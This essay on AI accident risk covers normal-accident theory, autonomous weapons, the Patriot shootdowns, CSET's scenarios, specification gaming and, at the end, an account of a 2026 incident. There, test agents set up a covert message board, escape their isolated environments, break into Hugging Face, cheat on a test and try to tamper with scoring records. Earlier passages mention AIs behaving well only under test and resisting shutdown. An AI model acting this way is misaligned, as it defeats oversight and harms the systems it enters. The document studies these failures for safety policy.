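Critics often object that agendas like Dafoe's draw attention and money away from harm that AI is already doing. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, argued in the *New York Times* in 2016 that fears of superintelligence were a distraction from problems such as biased software in policing and the courts. The people such software treats unfairly need help now, and the researchers who could help them have limited time.

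The agenda gives its critics some support. Dafoe wrote in the abstract that the consequences of AI might plausibly "dwarf other global concerns", which most readers would take as a ranking, although he said in the preface that he was not necessarily calling extreme risks the most important ones.

One reply is that markets and courts often deal with harms people can already see, whereas extreme risks may need preparation long before they harm anyone. In *Governing the AI Revolution*, slides for a machine-learning conference, Dafoe called it a misunderstanding to think that paying attention to a risk means believing it probable. Attention is worthwhile if it might reduce the risk.

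Another reply is that the two kinds of work overlap. Dafoe described many near-term security problems as "lite" versions of later ones, and wanted governments and companies to adopt good principles while the stakes were still fairly low. One of his examples was Google's photo software, which had labelled black people as gorillas. Google removed the label "gorilla", but Dafoe pointed out that this kind of fix does not generalise. A method that made systems reliably behave as their designers intended would help people whom current software insults or harms, and would be even more valuable for a much more powerful machine.

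The argument from overlap is sound, but critics can use it too. If work on present harms prepares people for later ones, researchers could simply start with the present harms. The argument also gives little support to the parts of the agenda that have no close present-day equivalent, such as international control of superintelligence.

Some evidence suggests that long-term fears about AI do not crowd out present ones. In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in three experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more in any case. This counts against the objection as a claim about public opinion. The experiments did not test how foundations and governments divide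 their research budgets, where money spent on one project is unavailable for another.

The case for the parts of the agenda without a present-day equivalent depends mainly on how long preparation takes. Dafoe asked his readers to imagine a leading laboratory that realises it could reach superhuman capabilities in important fields within 6 to 24 months. Negotiating a treaty and building an inspection system would probably take longer than that, so governments that waited until then to start would be too late.

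## Accident theory: Scharre and Danzig at CNAS

Dafoe thought researchers had concentrated on accidents with a single AI system and neglected the dangers of competition. Two CNAS reports covered accidents and military competition together. In February 2016, Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, examined what might happen when a weapon that chose its own targets went wrong. In 2018, Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, asked a similar question about new military technology in general. AI weapons hardly existed, so neither man had data on their failures, and both drew on what sociologists and engineers had learned from accidents with reactors, aircraft and missiles.

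### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the theory in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some accidents result from the way a whole system fits together, so better parts and more careful operators cannot prevent all of them. Two properties make a system prone to such accidents. It has *complex interactions* if its parts can affect each other in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. It is *tightly coupled* if one failure quickly leads to the next, leaving people little time to react. Perrow sorted organisations and technologies by both properties:

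| | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Simple interactions | Post office | Dam |
| Complex interactions | University | Nuclear power plant |

Operators at a nuclear plant may have only minutes to deal with a failure they do not understand. The parts of a university can also affect each other in unexpected ways, but most of its mistakes are not urgent. Engineers understand how dams fail, though a dam can fail very fast.

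The standard example is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, which Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, retells from Perrow's account:

1. A seal leaked, and moisture got into an unrelated system, which then shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor.
2. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, so their water could not get through. A repair tag covered the light that would have shown this.
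3. The reactor overheated and shut itself down, but its core kept producing heat and the pressure rose.
4. Another valve opened to release the pressure and then stuck open. Its indicator light failed too, and a third of the water in the core escaped.

The emergency systems had all reacted within 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to discover the one stuck open.

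Each of these faults was minor and preventable, but nobody had thought to prepare for this combination. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs of faults and 161,700 possible groups of three.

Perrow also doubted that any organisation could be well suited to such a system, because complex interactions require operators who can improvise, while tight coupling requires everyone to follow strict procedures immediately. He advised societies to weigh each technology's capacity for catastrophe against what they would lose without it, and to give up a few technologies entirely.

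### High-reliability organisations

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, thought this too pessimistic. In the 1980s they studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few serious accidents, such as air traffic control and the Navy's aircraft carriers. On a carrier's deck, jets land in quick succession close to fuel and bombs, and many of the crew are barely twenty and will leave within a few years. The researchers credited the low accident rate to constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of treating every near miss as a warning. Even a junior sailor can stop a landing. The crew follow strict procedures most of the time, but defer to whoever knows most when something unexpected happens. If the researchers were right, one organisation can be both strict and flexible, which Perrow had thought impossible.

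The two theories are hard to test against each other. When a dangerous system runs for thirty years without a disaster, the Berkeley researchers can credit the organisation, and Perrow can reply that thirty years is not long enough. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared them in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the record of American nuclear weapons. The near misses he found led him to side mostly with Perrow.

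Engineers offer another explanation for good safety records. Leveson (2019) argues in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* that nuclear command systems avoided catastrophe because their designers used conservative methods and kept needlessly complex software out of critical functions. This fits Perrow's theory, but it means that complexity is partly a choice. *Machine Failing* (2024) criticises both sides for neglecting how armed forces buy and develop software, which matters because a disciplined crew can do little about a confusing program that somebody else designed years earlier.

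### Damage potential

Scharre left aside the law and ethics of autonomous weapons and assumed that the weapons would work properly most of the time. He defined a failure, or loss of control, as any situation in which a system stops behaving as its operator intended. He asked how likely such a failure was and how much harm the system could do before someone corrected it. He called this possible harm the system's *damage potential*.

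How much damage a weapon could do depends heavily on a person's role in controlling it. With a person *in the loop*, the weapon waits for approval before each attack. With a person *on the loop*, it attacks unless someone intervenes. With the person *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene in time.

His clearest illustration compares four weapons that attack radars. All have the same fault in their targeting software, but the damage they could do differs greatly. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has selected, so it has little opportunity to find a wrong target. The Israeli Harpy circles for more than two and a half hours and selects a radar itself. Like the HARM, it can hit only one target, but it has far more time and space in which to make a mistake. The other two are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles. One needs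 a person to approve each target, so its operator could stop it after the first error. The other selects its own targets and could keep attacking the wrong ones until it ran out of missiles.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 24 March a battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft also failed. The operator still had to approve the shot, but trusted the computer, and both of the Tornado's crew died.

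The Army then kept its Patriots on standby. On 2 April one battery falsely detected an incoming ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery to "ready" to prepare for an engagement, without realising or remembering that it was in automatic mode and would fire at once. The interceptor hit an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators never established why it struck that aircraft.

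Scharre presents the losses of the F/A-18 and the Tornado as normal accidents. The F/A-18 case fits well, since it took a combination of interference, a forgotten setting and an aircraft in the wrong place. The Tornado case is weaker evidence for Perrow's theory. The identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and a Pentagon advisory board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Scharre acknowledges that the operators' excessive trust was also a training problem. A believer in high-reliability organisations could reasonably argue that a better organisation would have saved the Tornado's crew.

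Psychologists call such trust *automation bias*. Hawley led the Army's efforts to make Patriot operators more vigilant after the shootdowns, and he draws on that experience in *Patriot Wars*. Scharre quotes his description of the bias as "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation", in which the operator effectively hands control to the machine.

The Patriots' record in the war shows how rare failures add up. Two of their 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. But there were 60 batteries, and coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the batteries had perhaps millions of opportunities to mistake a friend for an enemy. The failure rate per opportunity was tiny.

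If each encounter has a probability *p* of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident in *n* independent encounters is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, a weapon is 99.99 percent safe in a single encounter. The chance of at least one accident is about 10 percent after 1,000 encounters and 63 percent after 10,000. A million encounters would produce about 100 accidents on average. An official who heard only the 99.99 percent figure might approve the weapon.

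### One fault in every weapon

In both Patriot cases, people noticed the mistake and stopped the battery from firing again. Scharre was more worried about weapons without such a check, and above all about large numbers of them with identical software. Soldiers make mistakes too, but because they differ from each other, thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once. If an unusual radar signal makes one drone attack its own side, it will probably do the same to every other drone with the same software that receives the signal.

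Suppose an army has 1,000 armed drones, each with a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, about ten will fail every day, and the army can plan for that. If they all share one fault that a rare condition triggers on one day in a hundred, the average is still ten a day, but all 1,000 will fail on the same day and none will fail on the other 99. A month of testing would find nothing wrong if the condition didn't occur during that month.

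An enemy makes this worse by deliberately looking for the condition. Nobody at Three Mile Island wanted the reactor to fail, but an army that learns how to confuse one enemy drone can try to confuse them all when it matters most. This is the Subversionists' worry from the RAND workshops, applied to a whole fleet.

Careful programming reduces software errors, but eliminating them from large systems is hard. Scharre cites figures of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines for ordinary software, which rigorous testing has sometimes reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at the lowest rate it would contain at least 2,000 errors. NASA eliminated virtually all errors from the space shuttle's code, but that code had only about 500,000 lines and took teams of engineers an enormous amount of work.

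### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes. Regulators first blamed a program that sold in 20 minutes what traders would normally have sold over several hours, and the high-speed trading programs that reacted to it. In 2015 the Justice Department charged a trader in London with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator said his conduct had helped cause the crash. Other researchers blamed a combination of causes.

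Scharre saw the episode as an example of the danger when competing automatic systems interact. Firms keep their programs secret, so nobody can test how the programs will behave together, and the programs act faster than people can follow. He feared a "flash war", in which one side's weapons react to the other's and a small clash grows before any commander understands it.

Most share prices recovered on the afternoon of the crash, and the exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. They then introduced "circuit breakers", which stop trading when prices fall too fast. On one day in August 2015, these interrupted trading more than 1,000 times. Two armies have no common regulator who could stop the fighting, and they cannot undo a missile strike.

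The analogy is a weaker guide to how often such an accident might happen. Trading programs interact millions of times a day because that is how their owners make money, whereas rival armies mostly keep their distance in peacetime. The Flash Crash is therefore most useful as evidence about what could happen in a crisis, when many automatic weapons might be close together and ready to fire.

### Scharre's advice

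Scharre advised armed forces to keep a person in the loop wherever communications allowed and to accept fully autonomous weapons only if the military need was very strong, but he did not call for a ban. His model was C-RAM, which protects American bases from rockets and mortar shells. The computer tracks the incoming round and marks off the sky around friendly aircraft, and a person makes a final check before the system fires. The person acts as a circuit breaker, so one mistake does not automatically lead to the next.

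He distinguished three rules for weapons that lose contact with their operators. A *fail-safe* weapon attacks only targets that a person has already approved. A *fail-dangerous* weapon may also use limited force to defend itself, and a *fail-deadly* weapon may look for new targets. He thought fail-dangerous weapons might sometimes be justified, but questioned how much armed forces needed fail-deadly ones. He also wanted governments to publish their policies on autonomous weapons and agree on common rules.

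Scharre doubted that the high-reliability approach would be enough. The SUBSAFE programme, which also fits the Belfer study's lesson about formal safety organisations, works for one small community in one navy. He thought it effectively impossible to hold every unit and every country with autonomous weapons to that standard.

### *Technology Roulette*

Danzig's *Technology Roulette* (CNAS, 2018) widened the argument from one kind of weapon to AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems. American strategy relied on having better technology than any rival. Danzig accepted the reasons for this but argued that superiority "is not synonymous with security". A superior force can deter an enemy from attacking, but it cannot deter accidents, because nobody decides to have one.

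Technological superiority may even add to the danger. Other countries almost always copy a new military technology soon after its invention, and many of them spend less on safety. An American advance therefore tends to give less careful countries a dangerous technology within a few years. Danzig warned that if another country accidentally released pathogens, computer viruses, radiation or AI systems, the release could harm Americans as much as that country's own people. He concluded that the American security establishment would "lose control of what it creates" on a number of occasions.

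This does not prove that the United States would be safer if it held back, since rivals might develop the same technology anyway. The argument is strongest when an American programme reveals that something is possible or gives others something to steal. Jason Matheny, the IARPA director for whom Allen and Chan wrote their study, used a checklist for this problem, which Danzig reproduced. According to Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), the questions include how long a major competitor or a well-funded terrorist group would need to turn a new technology into a weapon, whether the agency would regret developing it if someone stole it, and whether foreign intelligence services might misinterpret the programme.

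Danzig made three main recommendations. The armed forces should plan for accidents with some of the energy they devote to planning for attacks. Engineers should design systems from the start to limit the damage from failures and help people recover from them, because adding these protections later is extremely expensive, as the insecurity of computer networks shows. And the United States should work with its opponents on reporting systems, shared controls, joint emergency plans, norms and treaties.

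In his interview with Breaking Defense, Danzig also suggested that designers could build in off switches, as the makers of the Stuxnet computer worm did when they set it to stop after a certain date. Outside teams, he said, could look for weaknesses the designers had missed.

Cooperation with opponents is the most difficult of Danzig's proposals. A rival that learns how to make its weapons safer may also feel freer to deploy them, and a country that honestly reports an accident reveals a weakness. Danzig admitted the difficulty but pointed to nuclear arms control, in which hostile governments shared information and accepted inspections because they feared the same disaster.

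### How much a human in the loop can do

Scharre considered human supervision the best available safeguard, whereas Danzig called its benefit "little and declining" because commanders now see the battlefield almost entirely through computers. An operator who receives all the evidence from the machine cannot check the machine independently. Breaking Defense gives the example of a system that blames Russia for a North Korean cyberattack, so that a person must decide whether to retaliate against the wrong country.

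These positions can be reconciled. Scharre expected a person to stop a mistake from happening again, not to prevent the first one. That works if the person finds out about the mistake. After the Tornado was lost, other people on the same side knew that a friendly aircraft was missing. A leader who retaliates against the wrong country may not discover the error for months, if ever. A human in the loop therefore protects much better against failures when someone who does not depend on the system can quickly see the results.

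Having a person involved is also less of a protection when decisions must be made quickly. Scharre used "centaur" chess, in which people and computers play as a team, to argue that such teams can beat either alone. But he conceded in a footnote that when players have only 30 to 60 seconds to make a move, the person adds nothing and may introduce errors. The same problem is likely to arise in fast battles.

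Later work mostly supports Danzig. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe how over-reliance on a system can erode its user's ability to control it. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that under realistic conditions supervision of weapons turns into "rubber-stamping". DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the Pentagon should judge AI by how much control people actually keep over the whole process, rather than by where they stand in relation to the loop.

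### What the theory can establish without data

Accident theory gives good reasons to expect that complex autonomous weapons will sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw. It also explains why a clean test record is weak evidence of safety, since testers can try only a small share of the possible conditions. These conclusions do not depend on any data about AI.

Accident theory cannot predict how often failures will happen. "Inevitable over a long enough time" describes both a failure that happens every month and one that happens every million years, but a defence ministry should worry only about the first. Scharre recognised this difficulty and cited the physicist Richard Feynman, who investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000.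 NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The managers' estimate was too low by a factor of more than a thousand, even though the shuttle was much more familiar to them than an autonomous weapon would be.

The theory also cannot show that autonomous weapons would kill more people by mistake than soldiers do. Scharre accepted that machines might make fewer errors under normal conditions, but his argument was about the size of the worst failures. A government might accept a small risk of a very large accident in exchange for fewer small ones.

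UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, similarly argued that autonomous weapons could fail in unanticipated and harmful ways. It adds little independent confirmation, because Scharre drew on the work of John Borrie, a researcher at the same institute. Stronger confirmation would have to come from actual AI failures, the subject of CSET's later *AI Accidents*.

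### AGI, superintelligence and systems with their own aims

Scharre mentioned AGI once, in a footnote. He wrote that such a system might in theory adapt to new situations, which would fix the main weakness of existing automation, but would introduce "other potentially more serious challenges", and he referred readers to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for these. The word "superintelligence" appears only in that book's title, and the footnote is about AGI, so the report falls just short of "naming" on the scale used here. A more generous reader could count the reference to Bostrom as "naming", but it would not justify a higher rating.

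The executive summary of *Technology Roulette* mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and its recommendations depend on neither. Judged by that summary, Danzig's report does not reach "naming" either. Breaking Defense presents a military AI turning hostile as an extreme case and reports that Danzig considers simple error far more likely. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he called AI "a vastly transformative technology", which it could be without becoming superintelligent.

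Scharre's and Danzig's arguments don't depend on superintelligence, so someone who considers it impossible can still accept every step. The Patriot had no general intelligence, and the trading programs of 2010 were much simpler than current AI. An accident of this kind requires only that a person delegate a dangerous task to a complicated system and have too little time to intervene.

The argument covers only failures that nobody, including the machine, is trying to cause. Testing can reveal a stuck valve, but a system with aims of its own might behave well during tests because it knew it was being tested, as Bostrom feared. More testing would then make its operators more confident without making them safer. The system might also have reasons to prevent them from switching it off, whereas Scharre's human fail-safe and Danzig's off switches both assume a machine that does not resist.

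Damage potential would change as well. A malfunctioning drone stops when it runs out of missiles or fuel, so an analyst can put an upper limit on the harm. A system that can copy itself to other computers or acquire more resources has no such limit. Danzig told Breaking Defense that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, cannot think for themselves, copy themselves or change the code that controls them. He used this to explain why AI would be harder to contain, but did not ask what a system might use those abilities for.

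## Incidents and scenarios: CSET on AI accidents

Scharre and Danzig had to reason from reactors, missiles and share-trading programs because few AI systems had yet failed in public. Many had by July 2021, when CSET published the policy brief *AI Accidents*, in which Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner used these failures to work out what larger ones might look like. They invented a dozen scenarios, most of them based on real incidents.

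### From small failures to large ones

Arnold and Toner began with AI that was already going wrong in everyday use. Police had arrested innocent people because facial recognition software misidentified them, and social media algorithms had promoted harmful material that contributed to violence. Companies, governments and armed forces were preparing to put similar software into power stations, hospitals and weapons, where any faults that remained would do far more damage.

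Arnold and Toner thought AI was at the start of a gradual spread like that of electricity. Edison patented his light bulb in 1880, but it took until 1925 for half of American homes to have electricity. They did not count on better AI to solve the problem of accidents, because organisations often keep old software for decades. Airlines and stock exchanges, for example, still used COBOL, a programming language from 1960. The comparison with older software has held up only partly. Companies that run their models on their own computers now often replace them within a year or two, but armed forces may keep the software in a weapon for as long as they keep the weapon.

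A social media company can change a newsfeed overnight, but a regulator has to approve a new airliner, so one objection is that dangerous industries are more careful. Arnold and Toner granted that a few sensitive sectors might delay adopting AI for some time, but expected competition to make them adopt it eventually. Their example was the 737 MAX, which Boeing developed in a hurry to keep up with Airbus. Its flight software, which did not use machine learning, repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Allen and Chan had given this industry their best mark for managing catastrophic risk. The case shows that a careful industry can fail under pressure, but it doesn't show that such failures are common, since airlines make tens of millions of flights a year.

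### Robustness, specification and assurance

The CSET brief divides AI failures into three types, a scheme Arnold and Toner adapted from the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

| Type of failure | What goes wrong | A real case |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Unusual inputs make the system malfunction | In 2018 a Chinese system for catching jaywalkers mistook a face in a bus advertisement for a pedestrian |
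| Specification | The system pursues something slightly different from what people wanted | In the California wildfires of 2017, drivers said that navigation apps had sent them towards the flames, where the roads were empty |
| Assurance | People cannot monitor or control the system well enough while it runs | Police in Michigan trusted a facial recognition match and arrested the wrong man |

Two of the scenarios involve the same imaginary electricity company and show how the first two types differ. The company's software starts and stops power stations according to expected profit. An engineer elsewhere accidentally puts test data into a public feed, and the data show far too much electricity on the grid. The software shuts down several large plants within seconds and causes a blackout. This is a failure of robustness, and the company fixes it by making the software discard obviously wrong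 data. The following year, during a long heat wave, the new version receives accurate data and earns huge profits by changing the plants' output from minute to minute, until dozens of turbines break. This is a failure of specification, because nobody had programmed the software to account for wear and tear.

Assurance fails for several reasons. As JASON had noted, engineers cannot test a modern system on every possible input and usually cannot explain why it acted as it did. Users may also trust the system too much, as the Patriot crews did. In another scenario, software that directs New York's ambulances suddenly sends them all to a few hospitals in Queens. The dispatchers notice but do nothing, because the software's strange decisions have always turned out well before. Arnold and Toner adapted this story partly from Scharre's report. They adapted another, about a tanker that hits floating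 debris, from Perrow's book.

A real accident can belong to more than one type. In Michigan, the software made a mistake and the police failed to catch it. In one of the scenarios, insurgents steal the code of an American targeting system, then paint patterns on school buses that make the system identify the buses as enemy vehicles. Air strikes kill 140 children. The Air Force did not intend the deaths, but the insurgents did, so the scenario is closer to misuse by an enemy than to an accidental malfunction.

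### A false alarm over the Bering Strait

The most serious scenario begins with an imaginary American missile defence system called Global Eye, which can fire interceptors without waiting for a person:

1. Unusual weather over the Bering Strait, between Alaska and Russia, produces a glare on the horizon.
2. Global Eye's image-recognition software classifies the glare as a series of missile launches.
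3. The system fires interceptors, because a delay of seconds could mean missing a real missile.
4. Chinese early-warning radar detects the interceptors as they reach the stratosphere.
5. Chinese commanders believe that they are under attack and order a retaliatory strike.

Arnold and Toner based this on two real events. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false and reported it as such. Global Eye repeats this error, but without an officer who recognizes it. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

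The early steps are more believable than the last. Russia is much closer to the Bering Strait than China is, so Russian radar would probably have detected the interceptors first. By 2021 China had also promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and most analysts thought it stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which would have made an immediate nuclear response difficult. Interceptors alone are also weak evidence of an attack, although commanders with only minutes to decide might not wait to see whether missiles followed.

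A scenario like this can show that a chain of events is possible and where someone could break it, but not how likely the chain is. Suppose that a strike requires four things after the glare appears: the software misreads it, the system fires before anyone stops it, the other country mistakes the interceptors for an attack, and its leaders retaliate. If each has a 10 percent chance once the one before has happened, one such glare in 10,000 leads to a strike. If each has a 50 percent chance, one in 16 does. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Arnold and Toner claimed only that many scenarios like these would come true, not that any particular one would. That claim is easier to defend, because a class of accidents is more likely than any one member of it.

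Tadjdeh opened a column in the defence press, *How AI Could Go Disastrously Wrong*, with the scenario and quoted it at length. Toner told her that armed forces were a particularly high-risk area, since failures were more likely there and weapons raised the stakes. Toner said all three types of failure could affect armed forces, but that robustness was a top concern.

### Risk factors and recommendations

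Arnold and Toner expected severe accidents to be more likely in systems with what Perrow had called complex interactions and tight coupling. They expected the same where competition leads organisations to rush, or where users lack training or get bored. Like Scharre, they warned about many copies of a single model.

They made four recommendations to the American government:

1. Collect and share information about AI accidents and near misses, as the government already does for aviation, and consider making companies report some kinds of incident.
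2. Spend more on AI safety research, which received almost none of the billions going to AI.
3. Develop standards and tests, including a national "testbed" where public and private systems could undergo trials for safety and reliability.
4. Work with other countries, mainly allies but possibly also China, which faces the same risk of accidents.

These suggestions all make sense for the software of 2021, and none requires a forecast of how capable AI will become. But they mostly improve knowledge, and an organisation that already knows its system is unreliable may still deploy it if its competitors are about to deploy theirs. Only mandatory reporting would put any pressure on it.

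### Rudner and Toner on specification

CSET also published *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of short briefs explaining the technical research to policymakers. CSET points out in the introduction to the first brief that engineers can guarantee an extremely low chance of failure for parts of an aircraft but cannot do the same for machine learning. Later briefs covered adversarial manipulation, the difficulty of understanding what a model is doing, and specification. Specification is the closest of these to what researchers call *alignment*, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people actually want.

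Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain that designers train a system by giving it a mathematical score to improve, which is only a stand-in for what they want. They distinguish the *ideal specification* (what the designer wants), the *design specification* (the score the designer writes down), and the *revealed specification* (what the system actually does). Their example is a robot that has to move a mug without breaking anything.

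Some invented numbers show how the three can differ. Suppose the robot loses one point for every second it takes. The direct route takes five seconds but knocks over a vase, and the way around takes eight. The robot scores −5 on the direct route and −8 on the other, so it breaks the vase. If the designer adds a two-point penalty for hitting things, the scores become −7 and −8, and the robot still takes the direct route. It goes around only if the penalty is more than three points. The designer has to think of the vase in advance and judge correctly how much it matters compared with speed.

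*Specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, is an extreme case in which the system gets a good score by a method that has nothing to do with the task. In an OpenAI experiment, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle in a harbour, hitting the same targets and repeatedly catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. A program for playing noughts and crosses won by making moves that crashed its opponent's software. Animals do similar things. A dolphin in Mississippi, rewarded with fish for bringing litter to its trainer, hid the litter and tore off small pieces to earn more fish.

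Rudner and Toner thought the failures most relevant to officials were slower and harder to notice. Amazon built a tool to rate job applicants and trained it on the CVs of people it had hired. The tool therefore gave higher ratings to applicants who resembled past employees, most of whom were men, and marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Amazon's engineers took several months to discover this.

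The brief describes three possible remedies. A system can imitate people, but it learns only what people can demonstrate. It can learn from human feedback, as when a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from people who repeatedly chose the better of two videos. Or it can treat its score only as evidence of what its designers want, and act cautiously when a situation is unfamiliar. Rudner and Toner warned that none of these guaranteed success. Human feedback, for example, can be gamed. In one of the early experiments, which Arnold and Toner also mention, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the person judging it.

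Rudner and Toner explained training with human feedback a year before OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT and it became a standard way to make language models useful. They also wrote that machine learning would suit only "narrow, tightly prescribed settings" until researchers made significant progress on specification. This may have been sound advice, but companies did not follow it. They gave language models broad tasks, access to computers and long periods without supervision, while reward hacking remained unsolved.

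### Superintelligence and the choice of language

Neither *AI Accidents* nor the brief on specification contains the terms AGI, superintelligence or existential risk, so CSET's work does not reach "naming" on the scale used here. One sentence in *AI Accidents* comes close to Bostrom's concern: an AI system might "actively resist being controlled", perhaps through a strategy it learned in training. But the scenario that follows is about an autopilot that overrides the pilots, much as the software on the 737 MAX did, because its designers built it to smooth out sudden movements.

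The two briefs nevertheless draw on the literature on superintelligence. Both quote or paraphrase the computer scientist Stuart Russell's comparison of AI to a genie, which gives people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Russell made the comparison in a 2014 essay on why very capable machines might do irreversible harm to humanity. Arnold and Toner applied it to social media algorithms. The briefs explain the basic mechanism behind the fear of superintelligence but don't mention that anyone feared it.

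Toner's own views do not explain the omission. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, said in the episode *Helen Toner* that she had seen a need to prepare for transformative AI since 2016. In an earlier interview, *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris 2019), she deliberately described AI in modest terms, suggesting that people mentally replace "AI" with "advanced statistics" to see whether a statement still made sense. She wanted to show why a government cannot lock up a general method as if it were a new rocket. Few people worry that statistics will take over the world, so the same habit would also discourage talk of superintelligence.

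Toner gave a more direct explanation in 2025, in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*. She said that she belonged to the AI safety community, but that most of her colleagues were not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI was coming soon and would change everything. CSET relied on evidence, she said, and there had been a "giant gulf" between the systems researchers could test and hypothetical worries about AGI. That gulf had narrowed in the previous two years, so she hoped CSET would do more on the subject. She was describing CSET four years after *AI Accidents*, not explaining how the brief was written, but her account is consistent with its use of only technology that existed or probably soon would.

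Present-day language makes an argument easier to check and harder to dismiss as science fiction, but it also leaves readers to assume that the problem will stay about the same size, with more copies of the same fragile software in more places. The paper hardly mentions the possibility that the software could become much more capable, and that greater capability might itself make accidents worse.

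### What incident collections can show

Arnold and Toner took many of their real cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. OODA Loop's *AI Accidents Framework from the Georgetown University CSET* (2021) lists the database alongside their brief as a useful resource, and describes it as a project, at the time, of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large technology companies. CSET has since used the database for several studies. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* argues that hundreds of such reports can show how AI leads to harm in practice.

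The database's main strength is that a single well-documented case proves a failure can happen, and several similar cases can reveal a common cause. Before 2017 few people would have predicted that a navigation app might guide drivers into a fire. Once someone records the case, every designer of such an app can check for the same fault.

Counting the cases is much less informative, because the database depends on what people notice and report. Suppose 1,000 harmful incidents happen in one year and 5 percent of them reach the news. The next year there are 800, but journalists are more interested in AI and report 10 percent. The count rises from 50 to 80 even though there were fewer incidents. The database also does not record how often people used AI without trouble, so it cannot give an accident rate. It is also unclear what counts as an AI accident, as the inclusion of the 737 MAX crashes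 shows.

CSET has compared mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, each of which would miss different things. Mandatory reporting may reveal failures that nobody outside a company could see, but only those that fit the legal definition. Voluntary reports leave out whatever a company prefers to hide. Members of the public can report only harm that they recognise, and a job applicant unfairly rejected by software, for example, may never learn that software was involved.

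A more basic difficulty is that a database may contain no catastrophes even when the risk is higher than any government would knowingly accept. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 5 percent every year, there would still be a 60 percent chance of getting through ten years without one, because 0.95^10 is about 0.6. Ten years without a catastrophe would be strong evidence only against annual risks above about 26 percent. These calculations assume a constant risk, but the risk from AI is likely to change, which makes old records even less useful.

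Near misses can fill part of this gap, which is why Arnold and Toner wanted the government to collect them. They are also the easiest incidents to hide. The Soviet false alarm of 1983, now one of the most famous near misses, became public only in the 1990s.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Agents* are systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. The agents were taking a very difficult test of hacking skill, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. They were supposed to work separately, inside isolated computers. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of what followed.

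The trouble had started two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent left a note for others on a shared internal service during training. Agents began to use the service as a message board and later to reach the internet. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with a resulting breakdown in early July did not understand its significance. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had made a new one.

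Over the next few days, OpenAI's agents searched other companies' systems for answers to the test and broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July, and OpenAI took another day to connect its agents with the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were escaping from their test environments.

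Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems, spent a total of six days at OpenAI for an independent investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work. Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary that there were about 1,200 agents on the message board. Within four hours, the agents found a way to cheat on any question in the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, including by attempting to tamper with records.

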